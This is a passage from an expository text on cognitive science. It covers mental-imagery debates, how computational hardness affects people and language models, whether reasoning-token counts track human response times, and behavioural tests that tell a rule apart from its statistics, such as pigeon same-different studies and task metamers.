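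Suppose a map has a church at column 2, row 3, a beach at column 2, row 6, and a tree at column 8, row 3. The first model stores the map as an array of pixels and moves its focus one cell every 50 milliseconds. It needs another 400 milliseconds to process the word and press the button. Starting from the church, it takes 550 milliseconds to respond to "beach", which is three cells away, and 700 milliseconds to respond to "tree", which is six cells away.

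The second model stores only a list: church (2, 3), beach (2, 6), tree (8, 3). It finds the named entry at once, subtracts the coordinates to get the distance, then waits 50 milliseconds per unit before it responds. With the same 400 milliseconds for processing the word and pressing the button, it also takes 550 milliseconds from church to beach and 700 from church to tree. Here f lists the array's filled cells with their labels, and f⁻¹ fills in the array from that list.

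The array model also relies on an extra assumption, although the wait looks more contrived. A computer can read an array's cells in any order, and Pylyshyn points out that nothing in the data structure itself makes two cells neighbours. The array model takes longer over longer distances only because its designer made it move one cell at a time.

Anderson's example is the rotation of a letter. One model turns an array of filled cells by a small angle at each step. The other stores a description of the letter's lines and their angles, and at each step it adds the same small angle to the letter's orientation. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that a model using descriptions could go straight to 180° by swapping left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that a program could also redraw an array at 180° in one step, with no more computation than it needs for 10°.

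### Objections to the theorem

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies. One was the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. If the list in the toy example recorded only that the tree is east of the church and the beach is south of it, nobody could recover the array from the list. The function f would then have no inverse, and the list model could not determine which landmark was closer. Anderson had already excluded representations that lose information in this way, but had argued that a complete description can preserve everything in a picture. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for data that support an image model. Differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and Hayes-Roth thought this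 was probably true of analogue models of imagery.

Kosslyn and colleagues called the formal result uninteresting because adding an operation and its inverse to any theory produces a clumsier theory with the same predictions. They referred readers to Pylyshyn for a detailed criticism. Pylyshyn rejected Kosslyn's view of mental images as pictures, but he also rejected Anderson's pessimism. Physicists do not give up on a hypothesis just because some theory nobody has formulated might fit the data equally well, and Pylyshyn saw no reason for psychologists to do so.

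Kosslyn and colleagues also argued that the array model of letter rotation is better motivated than the description model. An array represents shape and orientation together, so a program that compares two arrays by overlaying them has to rotate one first. A description can keep orientation separate from shape, so a program could compare the shapes and ignore the orientation. The theories could also make different predictions. In Kosslyn's computer model, a larger image covers more cells and should take longer to rotate, and early data suggested that people do take longer to rotate larger images.

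Anderson could add another process to the propositional model to match this result, so the theorem still holds. But the reply shows that psychologists can test the theories they actually propose, with the processes those theories specify. Anderson largely agreed. A model can still fail, and every model equivalent to it then fails too. More than one explanation of a neural network can similarly fit the same evidence, though researchers can at least inspect and change the network's internal states.

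Anderson looked beyond behaviour to parsimony and efficiency. Parsimony might show whether people have one mental code or several. If pictures and words obeyed different laws, for example, a theory with a single propositional code would need more and more special exceptions. But parsimony would not show whether one of the codes was a picture. Efficiency could not show this either, and it favoured several codes over one. The programming language INTERLISP has separate structures for lists, arrays and strings because each suits a different kind of work, and this analogy led Anderson to find three mental codes plausible.

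Physiological data could be decisive. Anderson thought that if scientists saw a grid of activity on the brain's surface in the shape of an imagined object, further doubt would be unreasonable. In 1978 they had no such data, though they had evidence that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. But the right hemisphere might simply store propositions about what things look like.

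### Evidence from the brain

Some visual areas of the brain are laid out like a map, so that neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring points on the cortex. Kosslyn and Ochsner's *In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* describes a 1993 experiment that used positron emission tomography, which can measure blood flow, to scan participants as they imagined small or large letters with their eyes closed. Imagining small letters produced more activity towards the back of the visual cortex, which represents the centre of the field of view, and imagining large letters produced more activity further forward. Actual letters of those sizes should produce the same pattern.

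This came closer to what Anderson had asked for, but other results conflicted with it. In several imagery experiments, Per Roland and Balázs Gulyás had found no activity in the early visual areas. Kosslyn and Ochsner suggested that the participants in these experiments might have daydreamed in pictures during the resting condition used for comparison, or might have done the tasks without imagery. Both are possible, but a missing activation can hardly count against the theory if researchers can always explain it this way. By the early 2000s, most functional MRI studies of visual imagery had found activity in areas with a map-like layout.

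The activity might still be a by-product. In a companion commentary, Morris Moscovitch, Marlene Behrmann and Gordon Winocur pointed out that scans of healthy people cannot show whether imagery needs these areas, and that only patients with brain damage could show this. Martha Farah and colleagues had studied one such patient before and after surgeons removed the occipital lobe, which contains the early visual areas, from one side of the brain. They asked how close an imagined object could come before it overflowed the image, and used the answers to calculate the widest angle the patient's images could cover. That angle was about half as wide after the operation.

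Erasing half of a pixel array would have this effect, but deleting entries from a list of coordinates would not without further assumptions. The result is stronger evidence than the scans because the brain had changed. However, it comes from one patient, and someone who has lost half of the visual field may also have learned what seeing is now like and imagined things that way.

Brain imaging established that visual imagery often involves the visual cortex. Pylyshyn accepted that imagery and vision share some mechanisms, but argued that this reveals very little about the format of mental images. He proposed, as a starting point, that imagery uses the same kind of representation as other reasoning and differs only in its subject matter, though he admitted he did not really believe this. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and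 that evidence about the brain is crucial.

Neither the scans nor the patient showed that the layout of the cortex produces the response times. Activity can form a map on the cortex without the rest of the brain using the distances on that map, just as a program can read an array in any order. To show that the layout does produce the response times, researchers would have to alter the map and find that mental scanning or rotation times changed to match.

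## Accuracy and effort that follow a problem's computational hardness

The length of a rule and the angle between two drawings each measure difficulty for one kind of task. Computer scientists have more general measures, which they can calculate without knowing who or what will solve the problem. People, ordinary programs and language models all tend to do worse, or take longer, on problems that these measures class as hard. If a problem is hard for every kind of solver, we can't tell which kind produced a poor performance on it, though some researchers have taken this pattern as a sign of reasoning.

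### Why some formulas are hard

In a *satisfiability* problem, the solver has to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or", and every clause must be true. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly as the formulas grow, and a fast method for 3-SAT would also give fast methods for many other problems.

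Here is a small formula with three variables (as before, a′ means "not a" and + means "or"):

1. a′ + b + c
2. a′ + b + c′
3. a′ + b′ + c
4. a′ + b′ + c′
5. a + b + c

A *backtracking* solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and returns to an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction:

- Make a true. Clause 5 is now true, but clauses 1 to 4 depend on b and c.
- Make b true. Clause 3 now needs c to be true and clause 4 needs c to be false, which is a contradiction.
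- Go back and make b false. Clause 1 now needs c to be true and clause 2 needs c to be false, which is another contradiction.
- Go back to the start and make a false. Clauses 1 to 4 are now true, and making b true takes care of clause 5. The value of c doesn't matter.

Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula, so a program that guessed all three values at random would succeed 37.5% of the time. Each clause with three different variables rules out an eighth of all assignments, so solutions become rarer as the number of clauses grows.

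Almost all large random formulas have a solution if their ratio of clauses to variables is well below about 4.27, and almost none do if it is well above. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) show in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that MiniSAT, a standard solver, takes longest near this threshold. Far below it, a solver can extend almost any early choice into a solution. Far above it, contradictions appear after only a few choices, so the solver can soon abandon a whole branch. Near the threshold, the solver may set many variables before a contradiction reveals that an early choice was wrong.

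A program that only guesses can show the same pattern in its accuracy. A random formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. Suppose that there are ten variables, and therefore 1,024 assignments, and that the program tries 50 of them at random and answers "no solution" if none works. With 20 clauses, the average is 71 solutions, and on a formula with that many the program succeeds 97% of the time. With 43 clauses, the average is about three, and on a formula with three solutions it succeeds only 14% of the time. With 100 clauses, fewer than one formula in 600 has any solution, so "no solution" is nearly always right. The program's accuracy is high, then low, then high again, although it doesn't reason about the formula at all.

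### People and instance complexity

Researchers have looked for this pattern in people solving three NP-complete problems. In the satisfiability task, 24 people saw each clause as a light bulb with three switches and had to say whether they could turn on all the bulbs at once. In the travelling salesperson task, another 23 people judged whether any route through 20 cities was shorter than a given limit. The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether some of six items would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

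People got between 83% and 87% right on average, and they did worse near the threshold in all three tasks. In the first two tasks, where they could answer when they liked, they also took longer near the threshold, by about 16 seconds for satisfiability and 5 seconds for the routes.

The clause-to-variable ratio describes only the average difficulty of random problems. To measure the difficulty of a single problem, the researchers used *instance complexity*, the distance between the target in the question and the best possible result. If the shortest route through the cities is 100 km, it is hard to tell whether a route under 101 km exists, and much easier to tell for 150 km or 60 km. Despite its name, lower instance complexity means a harder problem.

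Instance complexity explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesperson problems, 47% for knapsack problems and 17% for satisfiability problems. The satisfiability figure may be low because instance complexity is zero for every formula that has a solution, however many solutions it has. In all three tasks, people were more accurate when a problem had more solutions.

The effects of hardness on time and accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for the number of clauses in a formula. Clause count was an obvious surrogate for hardness, because formulas with more clauses take longer to read, and people did spend more time on them. The researchers could count clauses exactly, so measurement error can't explain the remaining effects. The number of variables, cities or items was constant within each task.

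When a problem has no solution, someone who tries combinations at random should search for about the same time regardless of instance complexity. But people searched for longer when instance complexity was low. The researchers inferred that people also rule out whole groups of combinations at once, perhaps by noticing that certain clauses can't all be true together. This is better evidence than the overall correlation, because random search predicts a different result.

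For the routes, though, I think there is a simpler explanation. Someone who estimated the length of the shortest route by eye and compared it with the limit would also be slow and unreliable when the two were close. This would be like comparing two similar numbers, and would not require ruling out any routes.

The same problems can be hard for a backtracking solver, a guesser and someone estimating by eye, but for different reasons. The measures are meant to predict difficulty without assuming any method, so they are useful for deciding, say, when a financial product is too complicated for its customers, but not for identifying which method someone used.

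### Guessing and searching in language models

Hazra and colleagues generated about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables and gave them to five language models. In one version, they presented each formula as a restaurant order. For example, Jay, who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that there was none.

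GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Worked examples in the prompt made no difference there. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions.

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 10% figure should not be read as a limit on the much stronger models of late 2026. The more lasting result from Hazra and colleagues is that, among formulas that had a solution, the four weaker models did better when a larger share of all assignments satisfied the formula. This was true both near the threshold and away from it. R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the share.

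If a share s of the assignments work, a program that makes k independent guesses succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

When solutions are rare, the program's accuracy is roughly k × s, so halving the share of solutions halves it. The results for the four weaker models fit this account, but they also fit a systematic search with occasional slips, because a solver usually needs more steps when solutions are rare and so has more chances to go wrong. The falling curve therefore doesn't establish that these models were guessing.

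R1's flat curve is more informative. If R1 were guessing, its accuracy would depend noticeably on the share of assignments that are solutions, unless it made so many guesses that it almost always found one. R1 often failed to find a solution in the hard region, so its failures probably had some cause other than unlucky guesses. But a flat curve doesn't show that R1 was backtracking either. With ten variables, a program could check all 1,024 assignments in order, with occasional mistakes, and its accuracy would not depend much on how many were solutions.

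The text that R1 wrote before answering gives some idea of the cause. Hazra and colleagues found that in this text R1 tried values, followed their consequences and backtracked after contradictions, while GPT-4o's text described a search without backtracking. R1 also made mistakes that could cause it to fail regardless of how many solutions a formula had. It sometimes overlooked a clause, treated a variable as fixed after backtracking had freed it, or stopped before covering every branch. Its search was less organised when the formulas were presented as restaurant orders instead of lists of numbers. A general procedure for satisfiability should work on both, but a model must also translate the orders into clauses, and may make mistakes in doing so.

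Formulas with many clauses rarely have solutions, so a model can do well on them by treating a long prompt as a sign that there is no solution. Hazra and colleagues suggest that some models may do this. Researchers could test it with long formulas built to have a solution, which a model that relied on length would get wrong.

### Reasoning tokens and response times

Models can be compared with people on effort as well as accuracy, since people take longer over hard problems. The time a language model spends reasoning depends on the hardware, so researchers count its reasoning tokens. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that these counts predict how long people take on the same problems. The version published in PNAS covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, logic and judgements about causes.

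*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the results and the dispute that followed. Within a task, the correlation between R1's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average token count and average response time was 0.97. This second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to above 0.99, and because the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty.

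PNAS printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply. Marin Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to make the same point as Guest and Martin's two clocks. The reply was that the match is real and needs an explanation. De Varda and colleagues placed the match at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models both spend effort where the task demands it, whatever goes on inside them. This claim is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that people and models use the same procedure. A correlation is enough to support the weaker claim only because that claim leaves the mechanism open.

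In their letter, Ivan Vankov and four colleagues, including Jeffrey Bowers, reported that changing the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, hardly changed its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages for trivial problems such as 2 + 2. They concluded that the number of tokens may reflect wordiness learned in training rather than computation that the problem requires. De Varda and colleagues replied that text length is linked to accuracy and tracks several dimensions of a problem's complexity.

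Yueqing Hu, the summary's first author, argued in the remaining letter that the text might help steer the model towards an answer without describing how the model computes it. De Varda and colleagues answered that the text need not be an accurate description for its length to predict human effort. I think they are right, because a student's rough work can be a fair guide to how long a problem took even if half of it is wrong.

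### Changing the budget

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a model's effort setting. They gave six of the tasks to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Within tasks, correlations between token counts and response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the setting made almost no difference.

However, the setting also made almost no difference to the number of tokens. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang had warned before presenting their results that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in this case, but they then interpreted it as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because nearly identical token counts will produce nearly the same correlation.

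Their analysis of arithmetic is more useful. They compared easy and hard versions of problems in four ways, such as two numbers against three, or sums with and without carrying. The harder version drew more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The three effort settings gave nearly the same counts, so these are effectively 16 comparisons, but 15 or 16 out of 16 is still far more than chance. People were reliably slower with carrying when the problems were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar difference. Problem length can't explain why a model would write more for 27 + 15 than for 22 + 15, since the two are equally long. But a model that wrote out the carry as an extra line would write more, and so might one that had seen longer worked solutions for such sums.

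Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment in which Hu and colleagues studied smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning text of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long passages, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The full match therefore depends on how a model learns to write long reasoning text, as well as on the text itself.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

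People and models can show the same correlation across problems but behave differently within each one. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared people with five reasoning models and again found that both took longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, the models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time when they got it wrong. The title suggests that this is because people give up and models carry on.

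This difference could produce the correlation across problems by itself. Suppose that a model always writes 1,000 tokens when it succeeds and 3,000 when it fails, whatever the problem. It will average 1,200 tokens on an easy problem that it gets right 90% of the time, and 2,400 on a hard problem that it gets right 30% of the time. Its average doubles even though it never adjusts its effort to the problem. People fail faster than they succeed, so the same arithmetic would make their average times shorter on hard problems. Their longer times on those problems must therefore have some other source.

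One way to test this explanation is to leave out the wrong answers. When Arthur (2026) did this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the correlations did not change significantly. Long failures are therefore probably not the main reason for the match, at least on Arthur's task.

### Judgements without a formula

Arthur chose a task in which a problem's form gives little clue to its difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might learn that "some A are not B" tends to go with long solutions, and write more whenever the phrase appears. Abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, has no such markers. For example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The model must decide which explanation is more likely, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during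 a performance.

Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people and eight models. Item length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, so a model that simply wrote more about longer items would have appeared to match them. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlations between token counts and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models, compared with 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, which has no special training in reasoning. Arthur takes the ranking to mean that reasoning models capture something that ordinary text generation doesn't. But the difference between V3 and R1, which share a base model, was not significant (p = 0.22), so the experiment doesn't establish whether training in reasoning is responsible.

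Averaging token counts over several runs raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55. A single run is a noisy measure of how much a model tends to write about an item, and noise weakens correlations, so studies that ran each model only once may have underestimated the correlation.

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) set the difficulty in advance. The task was to decide which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a policy on hate speech. The choice is easy if only one post contains a serious slur, but if both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies. When the slurs were the same, the 1,854 people in the study took 31% longer, and the six models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

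Davidson's experiment varied the posts at random, so the effect on both people and models is causal, which the earlier correlations could not establish. The effect is also hard to attribute to rewards for solving this kind of problem, since the task has no correct answer. Davidson acknowledges that models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons. I suspect this tendency explains much of Arthur's results too. It would be a real regularity in how models behave, but not evidence that they weigh the options as people do.

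The strength of the match in Davidson's data depends heavily on whether the data are averaged. Token counts and response times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but at 0.85 to 0.93 after Davidson averaged them over each combination of slurs. Averaging removes the quirks of particular people and posts, so the higher correlations describe how effort varies between 28 types of comparison. They are almost no evidence of how well a model's effort predicts one person's time on one decision.

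The match also has limits. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented Italian words such as *mavinchi*, which have no meaning but may remind Italian speakers of words that do. In one experiment, people chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one, and in another they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The paper compared people's response times with the token counts of R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using two prompts. Only one of the eight correlations was significant, at 0.28, and eight tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time even if no correlation existed.

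Each experiment had only 50 items, so a true correlation of 0.3 would have reached significance only a little more than half the time. Still, if the correlation were that strong in all eight tests, several should have detected it. One likely reason for the difference is that people make these judgements from the sound and spelling of the words, while language models receive the words in arbitrary chunks. Writing more may not help a model that lacks the relevant information.

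### A small model that learned from search records

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what large models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether the models' effort follows a problem's difficulty or its familiarity. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training a small model on mazes they had generated.

They used A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. A\* gives every cell that it reaches a score,

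f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Suppose that the start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12). Moving to (17, 11) gives a score of 1 + 3 = 4, and moving to (19, 11) gives 1 + 5 = 6, so A\* explores (17, 11) first. In this example there are no walls in the way, and A\* finds the four-step path after 25 operations, each of which adds a cell to its list or explores one.

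Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and recorded every operation that A\* performed on them. They trained a network with about 380 million parameters to write out this record, or *trace*, followed by the path. The number of operations that A\* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly, and the researchers knew which kinds of maze the model was trained on.

All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of this kind. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of the model's traces and the difficulty of these mazes. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops, the correlation was 0.02. The model also solved only 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, although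 these are among the easiest problems for A\*. On some of them it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how hard it is to solve. The empty grids support this well, because difficulty and unfamiliarity predict opposite results there. The mazes with scattered walls are weaker evidence because the model solved none of them, and there is no reason to expect the length of a failed attempt to correlate with the length of a successful search.

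A second model, which Valmeekam and colleagues trained on mazes with scattered walls, avoids this problem. It solved between 20% and 62% of the mazes in each of five types. Across all five types, its trace lengths still correlated only loosely with those of A\* (rank correlation 0.51).

The first model had nevertheless learned more than what a trace looks like. Valmeekam and colleagues checked each operation in its traces on new mazes of a familiar kind. About 98% of the traces that led to a correct path were valid from start to finish. Because the mazes were new, recall alone seems an unlikely explanation. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works on loop-free mazes and fails on others.

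It is also limited by the length of the search. In another experiment, the model trained only on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range, 35% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. If the model had a fixed chance of error at each token, a 68% success rate at the middle of the training range would imply rates of about 52% and 48% for the longer mazes, and about 92% for mazes that need fewer than 1,000 tokens. The model solved only 73% of these shortest mazes. It did worse than predicted on both longer and shorter mazes, as we would expect if the procedure worked best on lengths like those in training.

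Valmeekam and colleagues then trained a model on shuffled traces, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the familiar kind, this model scored 83%, slightly better than the original's 80%, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained on the paths alone scored only 10%. The traces clearly help, but not because they describe a search of the maze being solved. Shuffling also made the length of a trace unrelated to the difficulty of its maze, so a model can benefit from writing a trace even if it could not have learned how long each maze should take.

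### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a model's effort can follow difficulty very closely on familiar problems and hardly at all on others, but they do not establish that large reasoning models work this way. The maze model learned one task from one kind of example and never saw ordinary language. Large models are trained on enormous, varied collections of text, and then on problems where correct answers are rewarded. Training on many kinds of problem puts more pressure on a model to learn a procedure that works on all of them.

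Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training on correct and shuffled traces with Qwen3 8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, and got broadly similar results. They also trained their small models further using rewards. Accuracy improved, but the traces did not become consistently more valid, and the traces from the model trained on scattered walls became much less valid. This makes it harder to dismiss the findings as specific to training by imitation. But both experiments used mazes, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that reasoning text need not mean what it appears to mean.

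The most useful test for large models would separate difficulty from its surrogates, as the empty grids do. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 wrote more on satisfiability problems in the hard region, but also when the prompt was longer. Satisfiability can separate the two because formulas above the threshold become both longer and easier. A model that responds to hardness should write less there, and one that responds to length should write more. Length seems to affect people too, since in the experiment with light bulbs they spent even longer on formulas above the threshold than on those near it, apparently because they had more clauses to read.

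## Behavioural tests that separate a rule from its statistics

Satisfiability formulas above the threshold happen to separate length from hardness, but researchers can also deliberately build cases in which an abstraction and a surrogate predict different behaviour. The hard part is thinking of the right surrogate, as some experiments with pigeons show.

### Sameness in pigeons and baboons

In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman taught four pigeons to tell "same" from "different". Each display had 16 small computer icons scattered over a grid, either all identical or all different, and the birds earned food by pecking one button for "same" and another for "different". After 4,800 trials they were right 93% of the time. With icons they had never seen, they were right 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Memory for particular icons can't explain their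 accuracy on new ones, but this doesn't establish that the birds had learned the concept of sameness.

But the displays also differed in variety, which entropy can measure:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of icons of kind i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and 16 different ones have an entropy of 4 bits. A bird that only judged whether variety was low or high would earn just as much food as one that checked whether the icons matched, and its method would work equally well on new icons.

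Mixed displays separate the two strategies. A bird that took "same" to mean "no differences" should call every mixture "different". Instead, the pigeons chose "different" more often as the mixtures became more varied. In one experiment, every mixture contained four kinds of icon in different proportions. With 13 copies of one icon and one copy each of the other three, the entropy is

−(13/16) log₂(13/16) − 3 × (1/16) log₂(1/16) = 0.24 + 0.75 = 0.99 bits.

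With four copies of each, it is

−4 × (4/16) log₂(4/16) = 2 bits.

The birds' choices changed with the proportions of each kind of icon, so the birds weren't just counting the kinds. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy explained 85% of the variance between types of display in three experiments, and the number of kinds explained 70%.

A more striking test used displays of only two icons. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 bits of 16 identical icons than to the 4 bits of 16 different ones. A bird that had learned from 16-icon displays and judged by entropy should therefore call them "same", even though comparing two icons looks like the easiest version of the task. The pigeons consistently called them "same".

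Pigeons did better with more icons even when their training included pairs. In *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination of Same From Different Visual Displays*, Young, Wasserman and Garner trained pigeons on displays of 2 to 16 icons and still found this improvement. It was limited to "different" displays, as expected if the birds were responding to entropy, because identical icons have an entropy of 0 however many there are.

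These results have two common readings. In the first, the pigeons have no concept of sameness and respond to variety much as they might respond to brightness. In the second, they have a concept of sameness that comes in degrees. Wasserman and Young, in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, favour the second reading. They argue that pigeons, baboons and human adults all use entropy, and that it seems to be the basis of the concept. In *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, six baboons also managed the task with new icons, and entropy described their responses to mixtures better than several rival measures.

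Graded responses don't show whether the pigeons learned a rule, since people also give graded ratings to odd numbers. The pigeons' errors on pairs are more informative. They put two different icons in the wrong category, whereas someone who thinks 3 is a better odd number than 447 still counts both as odd. This is good evidence that training had not taught the pigeons a relation between two items, which is what "same" ordinarily means. But variety is also an abstraction, because displays of completely different icons can share it and the birds applied it to new ones.

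Evidence against the rule did not show that entropy explained everything. Castro and Wasserman, in *Variations on variability*, changed entropy in several ways that should have had the same effect if the birds relied on entropy alone. Entropy explained much of the data, but not all. Young and Wasserman, in *Successive Same-Different Discrimination*, showed pigeons the icons one at a time. Accuracy on lists of identical icons fell towards chance as the lists got shorter, although such lists always have an entropy of 0. Entropy alone explained 68% of the variance in this task. A model that also included memory for recent icons and a gradual build-up of evidence explained 89%, though one would expect a model with more parts to fit better.

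### Task metamers

A rule usually leaves many statistical traces, and researchers can't list them all. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the statistics and used it to build new tasks. They call these *task metamers*, after pairs of lights that look identical but contain different wavelengths. A task metamer matches the statistics of a task generated by a rule, but isn't generated directly from the rule itself.

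The task is a game on a 7 × 7 grid. At the start, one red tile is visible and the other 48 tiles are covered. Each click reveals a tile as red or blue, and the player tries to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles follow one of eight rules. Under the copy rule, for example, a random 3 × 3 pattern appears in two places.

For each rule, Kumar and colleagues took boards that followed it, hid one tile at a time, and trained a small network to predict the hidden tile from the other 48. The network was usually right 95% to 99% of the time. They then made new boards by *Gibbs sampling*, a way to draw examples from a complicated distribution by changing one element at a time:

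1. Colour all 49 tiles red or blue at random.
2. Hide one tile, and use the network to calculate the probability that it is red, given the other 48.
3. Colour the tile at random with that probability. If the probability is 0.9, the tile turns red nine times out of ten.
4. Repeat this for every other tile, in random order, to complete one sweep.
5. Keep the board after 20 sweeps, or 980 recolourings.

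The finished boards should reflect whatever regularities the network has learned, but no step checks whether a pyramid has all its rows or a copy is exact.

To test whether the metamers matched the original boards, Kumar and colleagues compared three statistics. These were the number of red tiles minus the number of blue ones, the number of neighbouring pairs with matching colours minus the number without, and the same calculation for triples (a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour). The metamers did not differ significantly from the original boards, with two exceptions among the pair and triple statistics for the pyramid and symmetry rules.

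Eight hundred people then played 24 boards each, all from a single rule or all from its metamer. The artificial players, or agents, were recurrent networks, which carry information from one move to the next. Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of board for two million games, with a reward for each red tile and a penalty for each blue one. They scored people and agents by how many blue tiles they uncovered, compared with how many a program uncovered by clicking at random next to known red tiles.

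On average, people did better on boards made by the rules, and agents did better on metamers. The results for each rule are more mixed:

| Rule | Red tiles | People did better on | Recurrent agents did better on | Transformer agents did better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | a 3 × 3 pattern and its copy | rule boards | metamers | metamers |
| Symmetry | a shape mirrored across a line | no clear difference | metamers | metamers |
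| Rectangle | a rectangle | rule boards | rule boards | metamers |
| Connected | a closed loop | rule boards | metamers | rule boards |
| Tree | a branching shape without loops | rule boards | no clear difference | rule boards |
| Pyramid | a stepped triangle | rule boards | metamers | metamers |
| Cross | two lines that cross | rule boards | rule boards | metamers |
| Zigzag | a line that keeps changing direction | rule boards | no clear difference | metamers |

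People were also better than the recurrent agents on rule boards overall. Kumar and colleagues report that people did better on seven rules, but their detailed results show a significant advantage on only five. The agents were significantly better on trees.

They suggest that the agents may have learned some of the rules, such as those for rectangles and crosses. However, the transformers, which use the same type of network as today's language models, had different exceptions, so it is hard to say that neural networks in general can learn one of these rules and not another. Repetition may also explain the result for rectangles. A 7 × 7 grid has room for only 784 of them, so over two million games an agent would see most of them thousands of times.

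The metamers also leave some differences unmatched. All three statistics measure totals or nearby tiles, but the copy rule links tiles that may be far apart, so boards could match on all three and contain no copies. An agent that did badly on the copy rule might therefore be poor at using distant tiles rather than at learning rules. Because a small network generated the metamers, they contain only patterns that such a network can learn, which may be why other networks did well on them.

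The comparison with people has a similar problem, because their advantage on rule boards could come from familiarity with the shapes instead of a general tendency to look for rules. They had no training on the game, but they had seen crosses, pyramids and rectangles all their lives and had never seen a metamer. A fairer comparison would use rules that are equally new to people and models.

Kumar and colleagues also gave metamers to agents trained on rule boards. An agent that relied on the rule should do worse on boards that don't follow it. For some rules, the agents did as well on the metamers as on new rule boards, or better. The same agents played both, so differences in training can't explain this result, but the metamers may have been easier.

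Individual moves give more direct evidence. On one half-finished symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue if the board was symmetrical, while most of the ten people tested clicked one that had to be red. But Kumar and colleagues picked their examples from rules where the agent's scores on the two kinds of board were especially far apart, so the examples show how an agent can fail to use a rule but not how often this happens.

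### Transfer between tasks

The metamers keep the statistics and remove the rule, but a test can also keep the rule and replace everything else. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin et al., 2023) defines three tasks for this purpose. Tasks A and B follow the same rules but use different words, while task C uses the words of task A but follows different rules. If a model learns the rules from task A, training on A should help it with B, and training on C should not help with B.

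In each task, the model translated sentences from an artificial language into a logical notation. For example, one rule turned any subject and verb into the form VERB (SUBJECT). The training examples for task B were deliberately too simple to teach all the rules. Their sentences were nested at most two deep, while the test included sentences nested up to twelve deep.

An and colleagues tested two language models that were already old by then, T5 and GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of test sentences in task B that each model translated perfectly:

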